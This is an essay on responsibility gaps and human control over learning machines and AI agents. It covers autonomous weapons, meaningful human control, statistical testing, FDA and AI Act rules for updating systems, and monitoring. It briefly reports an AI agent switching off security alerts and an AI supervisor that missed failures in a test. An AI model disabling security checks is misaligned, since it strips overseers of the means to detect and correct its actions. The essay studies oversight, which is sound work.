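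No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own rules after the sale. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child, and a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designer must allow them. On this view, the designer, operator and user of the delivery robot are all blameless for the shortcut. Matthias adds in a footnote that a manufacturer may still be to blame for selling such a machine without properly advertising its dangers.

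Sparrow's example is an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be to blame. The programmers may have warned the army about this limitation, and they are no more responsible for an autonomous machine's actions than parents are for their adult children's. The commander ordered the deployment but didn't determine what the machine chose to do. Blaming the machine makes sense only if people could punish it, which Sparrow thinks would require it to be able to suffer. He also argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

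Sparrow concedes that a weapon may be close enough to long-range artillery if it is autonomous only in the sense that its user can't always predict it. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. In Sparrow's view, the gap in responsibility appears only when the machine really chooses its own targets. The delivery robot has only a learned preference for short routes, so by his standards the courier firm is probably responsible for the broken wrist.

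*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, on the grounds that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But complete control is too strict a requirement, since a driver on an icy road doesn't have it and is still to blame if she drives too fast.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons by banning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

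ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the law of war forbids weapons that users can't direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. If a weapon keeps learning after launch, its user may be unable to do either. Drone swarms can also show emergent behaviour, which a commander could predict only as a set of probabilities. The ICRC compares using a weapon that nobody can understand or predict to firing blind.

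The ICRC's claim is narrower than Matthias's and Sparrow's. In its paper, the ICRC leaves aside the problem of holding users to account, and insists that people remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. It also doesn't expect anyone to foresee each strike, since by its own definition the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. Even so, it would ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. It wants commanders to be able to judge every possible strike in advance, which they can do only if limits on targets, area and time keep the number of possibilities small.

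### Dogs, soldiers and ranges of outcomes

People control many things they can't predict in detail. A dog's owner doesn't know which tree it will stop at, but she knows it comes when she calls and leaves the postman alone. In a related argument from 2019, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm.

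If this is right, control doesn't require foreseeing each act, and the second premise of the argument is false. A person can control a range of outcomes by making sure everything in the range is acceptable. If every route the robot could learn were safe, nobody would need to know which one it would take. The idea also fits Chin and colleagues' definition of control as reliably achieving one's goals.

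The comparison with dogs is limited because people have kept dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what they can do. Nobody has long experience with a robot that came onto the market last year, so its range of possible behaviour is partly a guess. A dog also usually growls before it bites, and other dogs don't learn to bite because one did. If the courier firm's robots share what they learn, all fifty could be crossing the ramp by the next morning.

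A commander can also explain the purpose of an order to a soldier, ask whether the soldier has understood it, and rely on years of training. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that none of this works reliably with AI agents. Many agents will readily say that they understand, but the conversation may not change how they act. Adult soldiers can also be held responsible for their own actions. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them but aren't mature enough to be responsible.

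So this reply succeeds only if somebody has established the range beforehand and can keep the system within it. The courier firm controlled the robot in this sense if it had checked where the robot could go and was able to keep it away from dangerous places. If the firm relied on a manufacturer's assurance that the robot never leaves the pavement, the fault lies mainly with the manufacturer. The customer only ordered a delivery, so she did not control the robot in this sense.

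### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from Fischer and Ravizza, as Matthias did, but reach a much more hopeful conclusion. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about people's everyday actions. They hold that people are responsible for an action if they have *guidance control* over it, which has two conditions:

- The process that leads to the action responds to reasons. In a wide enough range of situations, a strong reason against the action would have prevented it.
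- The process is the person's own. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may hold her to account for them.

An agoraphobic who can't leave the house to help someone in the street fails the first condition, because he recognises the reason to go but can't act on it. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. Neither condition requires a person to predict what will happen. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin doesn't know how the coin will land, but she has chosen to rely on it and can't blame the coin for the result.

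#### Responding to the right reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory from processes in a person's head to processes that include machines. Their first condition is *tracking*, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let *R* be a reason against crossing the ramp, such as a cyclist on it. The robot tracks *R* if both of these are true:

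- If *R* were present, the robot would not cross.
- If *R* were absent, the robot would not hold back on account of *R*.

Good results don't prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by checking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. The robot's forty safe crossings could likewise have come from checking for traffic or from luck. The manufacturer could find out by simulating the ramp with cyclists on it. A robot that waits for them is responding to the right reason, even if nobody foresaw that it would use the ramp. Behaviour can therefore be unforeseen and still be under control in this sense.

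The cyclist's accident suggests that this robot did not wait, and so tracked the reason to be quick but not the reason to be careful. Baum and colleagues describe a similar failure, using Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between reasons close to an action and more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may slow down, merge and give way perfectly but still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

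With tracking, it is hard to say whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and it does what she wants, she and the weapon meet the conditions for such control, and she is guilty. By the same logic, a courier firm that cares only about speed has more control over its robots than one that sincerely wants them to be safe. That seems right about the first firm, which got what it wanted, but it could assign too little blame to the second if that firm never checked whether its robots' behaviour reflected its concern for safety.

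#### Finding someone who understands

The second condition, *tracing*, partly addresses this problem. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. This person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would be driving. Operators likewise have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

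Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't claim that this always closes the gap. In one of their examples, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders do, but they overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the tracing condition, because it requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for it.

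Something similar could easily happen with the delivery robot. The manufacturer's engineers might know that it looks for shortcuts, but assume that the courier firm will fence off dangerous places. The firm might know that the robot learns, but think that it only learns to avoid lampposts. Tracing then fails, and the robot should not have been on the street. If one manager at the firm knew about the shortcuts and accepted responsibility for them, the accident would trace back to her decision to send the robots out. It can't be traced to the customer, because nobody has told her how the robot works.

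Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, argues that tracing needs more than facts about what people caused and knew, because those facts don't help with unknown unknowns, the dangers nobody thought of. If nobody at either company ever imagined a robot on a ramp, knowledge can't be used to trace responsibility to anyone. Kuilman concludes that people need norms that settle who ought to answer for a system. This seems correct, because it is hard to say what the manufacturer should have known without first saying what manufacturers owe to cyclists. Kuilman also asks whether designers should answer for what their product invites but doesn't force users to do. The button marked "fastest delivery" is a small invitation of that kind, and the manufacturer or the firm, not the customer, decided what it would make the robot do on the street.

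### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing don't specify what an engineer should build, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four properties from them that are more practical. The table shows how these properties apply to the delivery robot.

| Property | What it would have required |
|---|---|
| The system has explicit boundaries, both technical and moral, and stays within them | A statement of where the robot may go, which covers what it *can* cross and what it *ought* to cross |
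| People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | The firm knows that the robot looks for shortcuts, and the robot can represent a ramp as a place where people may get hurt |
| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility calls for | Whoever answers for the robot's routes can see them and change them |
| Explicit links connect the machine's actions to decisions by people who know that they are responsible | A record that leads from the crossing back to the decision to reward speed, and to the person who made it |

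Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues base the first property on the *operational design domain*, the car industry's term for the conditions in which an automated car is supposed to work, and add a moral side to it. Everyone knows that a hammer shouldn't be used to injure people, but nobody can assume the same shared understanding about a robot that learns. The researchers admit that the boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about morals.

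The third property is that responsibility must not exceed authority, and authority must not exceed ability. The customer can't change the route, so she should bear no responsibility for it. The firm has the authority to withdraw a robot, but if it can't see the learned routes, it can hardly decide when to do so. The property makes more sense as a design requirement, under which the firm must get a map of the routes before it takes on responsibility for them, than as an excuse, because excusing firms that can't see the routes would reward them for staying ignorant.

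Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth property is stricter than tracing. It requires not only that somebody understood the risk, but also that investigators can work back from any harmful outcome to the decisions behind it, and that people who make such decisions know at the time that they are responsible for them.

Researchers from several fields came up with all four properties by brainstorming, and illustrated them with automated driving and a program that assesses job applicants. Brainstorming is a sensible way to arrive at proposals, but it doesn't show whether systems with these properties cause less harm or make it easier to settle who is responsible.

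### Deployment as the controlled act

Even if nobody controlled the crossing, somebody decided to put a learning robot on the street. That decision was foreseeable, and people could influence it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) looks for a basis for human responsibility in a difference between human and machine behaviour. An obvious difference is that somebody has to switch the machine on. Switching it on isn't wrong in itself. Whether the courier firm is to blame depends on what it knew about the risk and what it did about it.

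The firm can know a lot about the risk without predicting any particular accident. Suppose the fifty robots together try a hundred new shortcuts a week, and one new shortcut in a thousand is dangerous. They try 5,200 in a year, and the chance that none of them is dangerous is 0.999⁵²⁰⁰, or about half a percent. The firm can therefore be almost certain that some robot will try a dangerous shortcut within the year, even though it can't predict the street or the week.

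Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it. He writes that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors, and so it doesn't help to settle responsibility. He is right if people can be responsible only for the particular error. But people who decide whether to deploy a system choose among risks, and they need to know the rate of error to do so. A firm that deploys its robots without trying to find the rate has made a worse decision than one that measured it and found it low.

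His better reply is that society can't do without learning machines. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Patients there would be worse off if clinics refused to use it, so using it seems blameless even though some patients will get a false diagnosis. The argument is far less convincing for machines that deliver takeaway meals, because people on bicycles can do that job.

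#### Answering without being at fault

Sometimes the decision to deploy is reasonable. If the courier firm had tested the robots carefully and found that they injure fewer people than couriers on scooters do, it would have done nothing wrong, even though the cyclist still has a broken wrist.

Baum and colleagues argue that the person who deploys an AI agent should answer for its actions even when they are unpredictable. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. She can't review each message without losing the benefit of the agent, but she can set out rules and values for it beforehand, inspect its work afterwards and refine the rules. If it still leaks a confidential result to a journalist, she owes the people affected an explanation, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this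 *strict moral answerability*, and it applies whether or not she was at fault.

This helps because "responsible" is ambiguous, as Matthias notes. It can mean that people should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that they deserve reactions such as resentment and praise. His argument shows at most that nobody deserves resentment for the shortcut, so someone may still have to explain to the cyclist why a robot was on the ramp.

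Baum and colleagues also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, which can place responsibility with different parties. In a specification failure, the firm using the delivery robot never ruled out ramps. In a translation failure, the firm ruled them out, but the manufacturer's software didn't turn the rule into something the robot could follow. In a compliance failure, the robot had a workable rule and broke it. In an inspection failure, the robot's log showed forty crossings, but nobody at the firm looked. The operator is responsible for failures of specification and inspection, and the designer for failures of translation. The designer would also be responsible for a compliance failure if better testing could have revealed it.

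Luck remains a problem for any view that puts the blame on deployment. A firm in the next town that uses the same robots in the same way has made the same decision, even if no cyclist comes along. It seems unfair to blame only the firm whose robot injured someone. People could blame both firms equally for the risk they took and ask only the one whose robot caused the injury to explain and pay for it, which is roughly what strict answerability allows.

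In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a simpler arrangement, a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that blaming a commander would be unfair, because the commander has agreed to it. The courier firm's director could sign a similar promise, but it would give her no control over the robots, and a company might well find someone willing to sign in return for the salary. The promise would be more useful if the signatory could also keep the robots in the depot.

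### Whether the gap matters

Some philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more precisely when these gaps occur and why they matter. On this view, existing institutions can deal with any remaining uncertainty.

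Accidents that are nobody's fault are not new. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. In the case of the delivery robot, people who don't worry about responsibility gaps would have the courier firm's insurance pay the cyclist and the manufacturer correct the software, and would ask nothing of the customer. Many legal systems similarly make dog owners pay for a bite even if they were careful.

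Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, note that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci split the responsibility gap into four. In the case of the robot, these concern who deserves blame, who owes the cyclist an explanation, who has to answer to the town, and who must prevent the next accident. An insurance payment settles none of these questions. Blame is probably the easiest to do without. The lack of a duty to prevent the next accident is the most dangerous gap, because the robots may go on using the ramp. A missing explanation matters more in war, where Sparrow thinks enemies and their families are owed at least that much respect.

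#### A theorem about shared responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga take a position almost opposite to Königs's. They proved that for some groups of people and AI agents, no scheme for assigning responsibility to individuals can meet all of these conditions:

- Nobody is responsible without having contributed to the outcome.
- Nobody's responsibility exceeds what they could predict.
- For every type of outcome, somebody bears more than a trivial share.
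- The shares add up to the whole.

The conditions conflict when people and agents influence one another in a loop and the agents are too autonomous. An agent's autonomy, Λ, is here roughly the part of its behaviour that humans haven't approved and that depends on information its supervisor doesn't have. The threshold for Λ is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest such loop.

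Simple arithmetic gives the same threshold. If each of the *n* members can predict at most a share 1 − Λ of the outcome, together they can bear at most *n*(1 − Λ) of the responsibility, which is less than all of it when Λ exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. One dispatcher and one delivery robot that adapt to each other therefore cannot bear all the responsibility between them when more than half of the robot's behaviour is autonomous in this sense.

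The theorem depends on conditions, two of which are doubtful. The Mars vehicle example suggests that responsibility need not add up to the whole, since some accidents are nobody's fault. The law also doesn't always limit responsibility to what people could predict, as the dog owner example shows. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention a rule that lets courts hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that can't be divided. Their result is best understood as a reason not to look for a single culprit. The cyclist could demand an explanation from both companies without anyone calculating each company's share of the responsibility.

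### A graded answer

Most of these views agree on more than they seem to, because they are about control over different things. The table lists these things separately for the delivery robot.

| What somebody would have to control | Cognitive control | Decisional control | Behavioural control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robots go out | The firm knows that they learn, and can find out how often this goes wrong | The firm can use bicycles instead | The firm can recall the fleet and count the robots in the depot |
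| What the robots learn to prefer | The manufacturer knows that it rewards speed, but not everywhere this will lead | The manufacturer can reward caution as well | The manufacturer can change the reward, but sees the effect only gradually |
| Whether a robot crosses the ramp that day | Nobody knows about it | Nobody chose it | Nobody is watching who could stop it |

Matthias is right about the bottom row, but wrong to conclude from it that nobody was in control at all. The courier firm kept decisional control over deployment after everyone had lost cognitive control over particular crossings. The manufacturer kept considerable control over the goals the robots learn. The customer doesn't appear in the table, and none of the views gives a good reason to blame her.

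However, people have decisional control over deployment only if they are informed and able to refuse. If the manufacturer had told the courier firm that the routes were fixed, the firm wouldn't have known what it was choosing, and most of the responsibility would move to the manufacturer. A clinic with no pathologist has the information but can hardly refuse. The firm in the example knew that its robots learned, and it could have used bicycles instead, so it had a real choice even if it didn't know the exact risk. When people know that they can't estimate a risk, they have a reason to refuse or to start with one robot. The ICRC's proposed ban applies the same reasoning to weapons, where an experiment would be too dangerous.

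The firm also decides every morning whether to send the robots out. On the first day, nobody had thought that a robot might cross a ramp. Once a driver has complained, the firm can foresee the next crossing quite well, and it is much more to blame if it sends the robots out unchanged. The excuse of unpredictability therefore weakens over time, provided that complaints reach somebody who can act on them.

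All of this assumes that someone can still reverse the deployment. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents that keep operating after their owner has died, or whose owners hide behind anonymous shell companies. It suggests that states and third parties need ways to hold the AI itself, or some entity associated with it, accountable. Cutting off an agent's money or computing power would stop it whether or not it can suffer, so Sparrow's objection that nobody can punish a machine is less of an obstacle here. Until somebody cuts off those resources, nobody has control of such an agent, even in the top row of the table.

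## Limits and monitoring for behaviour that cannot be predicted

The courier firm whose delivery robot injured a cyclist could not have known that the robot would cross that ramp on that day, but it could have limited where its robots went, started with one robot, watched their routes and kept a way to recall them. People rely on such measures when they can't predict exactly what a system will do.

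| Measure | With the delivery robots | Kind of control it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The manufacturer counts failures on trial routes | Cognitive, because people learn roughly how often the robot fails |
| Operating limits | The robots may use only mapped pavements, in daylight | Decisional, because people choose an acceptable range beforehand |
| Restricted permissions | The robots can't change their own map | Decisional, because some decisions stay with people |
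| Staged release | The firm sends out one robot, then five, then fifty | Decisional, because the firm can still refuse the rest |
| Monitoring in use | Staff review new routes every evening | Cognitive, because people find out what the robots have learned |
| Withdrawal | The firm recalls the robots and counts them in the depot | Behavioural, because people act and see the effect |

### What a clean test record shows

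Suppose the manufacturer runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failure. If the robot fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%, so the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For large numbers of trials, the 95% bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

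That sounds reassuring until many people use the system. The table shows what different clean records still allow at a million uses a day.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Failures a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%.

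The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run the same 30 situations 100 times each, and the result depends only on the situation, they have only 30 independent trials and a bound of almost 10%.

The trials must also resemble actual use. A robot that fails only in snow, on 5% of trips, will pass every test run without snow, but in a snowy week its failure rate will be fifty times the supposed limit. Even testers who sample actual use fairly will often miss rare conditions. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 uses, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 trials includes it, yet with a million uses a day it will occur about 100 times daily.

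If the system learns, the bound applies only to the version that the manufacturer tested. The manufacturer can test again after every change, but repeated testing makes it more likely that a version that fails too often will pass by chance. A version with a failure rate of just over 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the manufacturer tests such a version every week, the chance that at least one passes within a year is about 93%.

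### Limits, permissions and staged release

Operating limits are the stated conditions under which a system may act. For automated cars, they typically cover the type of road, other road users, obstacles and the weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that a human driver is responsible outside these limits. Whoever sets the limits controls the range of actions the car may take but does not control each action.

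A limit has little effect unless something enforces it. Knight Capital's account limit, for example, couldn't block any orders. The system or its supervisor must also be able to detect when the system has reached the limit. The ISO/IEC specification on controllability classes uncertain states as unsafe. By that standard, a delivery robot that can't detect whether it is still on the pavement should behave as if it isn't. This is a sensible default, although it will cause some needless stops.

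Restricted permissions are more dependable because they don't rely on the system's own judgement. A robot with no means of changing its map can't change it, whatever it learns. The OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts evidently had the access it needed to do so. But an agent with fewer permissions gets less done, and if people have to approve all actions outside those permissions, they may soon approve them without looking.

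Releasing a system in stages limits the harm while people learn how it behaves in use. If a system would be used a million times a day at full release and fails in 0.1% of cases, releasing it to 1% of its eventual users causes about ten failures a day instead of 1,000. Ten failures are enough to reveal the problem if someone notices them. But if staff hear about only one failure in twenty, receiving no reports after 10,000 uses shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

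The last step is withdrawal, but the term can mislead because the EU's AI Act distinguishes it from recall. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "withdrawal" means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" means getting it back from the organisations that use it or disabling it. Withdrawal in this legal sense would therefore not remove any of the fifty robots from the street.

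### Medical devices that change after approval

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. For software that improves with new data, this could mean an application for every major update. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews certain future changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. The FDA proposed this approach in 2019 and Congress authorised it in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

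The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, how often updates will happen and whether software makes them automatically.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
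- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

The current edition of this FDA guidance, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizing the device.

Changes must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer might get permission to retrain a program that reads lung scans so that it can process images from a new make of scanner, but not so that it can detect heart disease. If an update doesn't meet its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update.

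The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. This prevents a slow decline that comparisons with only the previous version would miss. If each update were allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points while each passed its comparison.

The plans can cover software that keeps learning. The FDA says it will consider automatic changes, and suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for them. But manufacturers generally lock their programs after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI. Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a plan works for a locked program. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same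 statistical targets as the original program. The developers used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and testing sets, and checked that the new version was not inferior for subgroups of patients. The update replaced one fixed version with another, which is much easier to test than a program that keeps changing.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that public documents included a plan for notifying users in 74% of cases. In the rest, the manufacturer may well have such a plan, but a doctor can't tell from these documents how she will learn that her device has changed.

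### The AI Act's rules for systems that keep learning

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Before release, a system must go through a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 (European Commission online edition) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, meaning a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the earlier assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

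For systems that continue to learn, however, changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. According to *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, the provider must also have assessed these changes at the time. A provider therefore can't just declare that its system may change in any way.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the declaration must be, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model elsewhere. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. This choice matters more because Article 43 lets providers of most listed high-risk systems, including recruitment software, carry out the assessment themselves. The same company then sets the bounds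 and checks whether they are acceptable, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it.

Schnurr gives examples of ordinary changes that fall into a grey area. A retailer's personnel department might retrain its applicant-ranking program on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift the program's performance across demographic groups. The department might also change the scoring weights on the vendor's settings page, which could change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same.

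*Article 15* covers a danger of learning in use, the *feedback loop*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the ranking program learns from the careers of people the company hired. Applicants it wrongly ranks low don't get hired, so they never produce the data that would correct it. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and address any loops that remain. One remedy would be to interview a few applicants regardless of their rank. The extra interviews would take time, but without them the program's record could look excellent because nobody tests its rejections.

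Providers must also monitor their systems after release. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first of those requirements apply.

### What declared bounds leave out

Under both sets of rules, people can approve a change without knowing exactly what it will be. The FDA and the manufacturer cannot predict what a retrained program will have learned, but they can specify which parts of it may change, what it is for and which tests it must pass. People therefore keep decisional control over the limits of the change, even though they have lost cognitive control over its details.

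The bounds cover only what somebody thought to declare and measure. An update can pass every accuracy test and still slow doctors down if no test measures their speed. The rules on modification cover only changes to the system, so monitoring has to catch problems caused by changes in the world around it. For example, a locked program for reading scans may become less accurate because the hospital starts treating older patients.

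Schnurr notes that general-purpose AI systems generally have no first assessment to compare a change with. An AI agent with access to all of a company's software might start contributing to hiring decisions even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr finds the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. Restricting the agent's permissions would be more useful here, because it can't rank applicants if it can't open their files.

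### Whether monitoring catches failures

Monitoring catches some failures. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports on a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, were associated with 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls occurred within a year of authorisation. Ordinary use evidently exposed faults that checks before release had missed.

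But recalls include only the failures that somebody noticed. The other 890 devices may have worked well, or nobody may have looked closely enough. *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident could have the same weakness. It covers outcomes such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, but nobody may ever be able to trace such an outcome to a program that slowly becomes less accurate.

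Companies with direct access to their systems' records can also be slow to discover incidents, as OpenAI was with some of those involving its agents from June 2026. Automated monitors are faster but unreliable, as the AI supervisor was in AISI's test.

False alarms add to the problem when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor misses 19% of failures, as that supervisor did at its best, and wrongly flags 1% of normal uses. At a million uses a day and a failure rate of 0.1%, it catches 810 failures and misses 190. It also raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in thirteen is real. Staff who check these alarms will have good reason to expect each one to be false, and that expectation leads to complacency.

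Checking a random sample avoids some of these problems. If staff examine 3,000 uses a day and the failure rate is 0.1%, they can expect to find about three failures. If the rate rises to 1%, they will find about thirty, and the change will be obvious. They will miss nearly all failures, but they will know roughly how many there are and whether the number is growing. This works only if they can tell whether the program has failed, and finding out may take months if it predicts, for example, whether a patient will relapse.

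### When every system stays within its limits

Limits on individual systems don't necessarily limit what the systems do together. If each of the courier firm's fifty robots is allowed to wait on a ramp for up to a minute, robots arriving one after another can block it for most of an hour. A trial with one robot wouldn't reveal this. Similarly, most of the trading programs in the Flash Crash seem to have worked as designed.

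Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses this estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises alarms earlier for those A rated high-risk. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on C's alarms. Each system has passed its own assessment.

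The vendor of System A then releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so by itself it probably isn't a substantial modification. But improving A can still make the whole chain less safe, because B and C may now receive a different range of risk scores from the one their vendors validated them for. System C may get worse at spotting patients in trouble although nobody has changed it, and D will pass the error on.

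The FDA's impact assessment covers how a manufacturer's planned changes affect one another and the rest of the device, but not another company's product on the ward. Schnurr considers the AI Act's provisions on cooperation between companies and on monitoring after release particularly relevant to chains of products from different companies, but leaves open how to apply the idea of substantial modification to these chains and who should be responsible.

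The hospital is probably in the best position to notice the problem, because it is the only party that sees all four systems. Before accepting the update, it could run the old and new versions of A on the same recent patients and check how many of C's alarms would have changed. To do this, it needs advance notice from A's vendor, enough technical staff to run the comparison, and the right to keep the old version in the meantime. If A updates itself overnight, the hospital has no time to test the update and no way to delay it, even though every change was within the declared bounds.

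Markets have no equivalent of the hospital, because no trading firm can see all the others' programs. Somebody therefore has to limit the combined result, as the futures exchange did with its automatic pause. Such a limit can work without anyone predicting which programs will interact or how, but it requires an organisation with authority over all the programs. A town could similarly cap how many delivery robots may be on a street at once, whichever company owns them.
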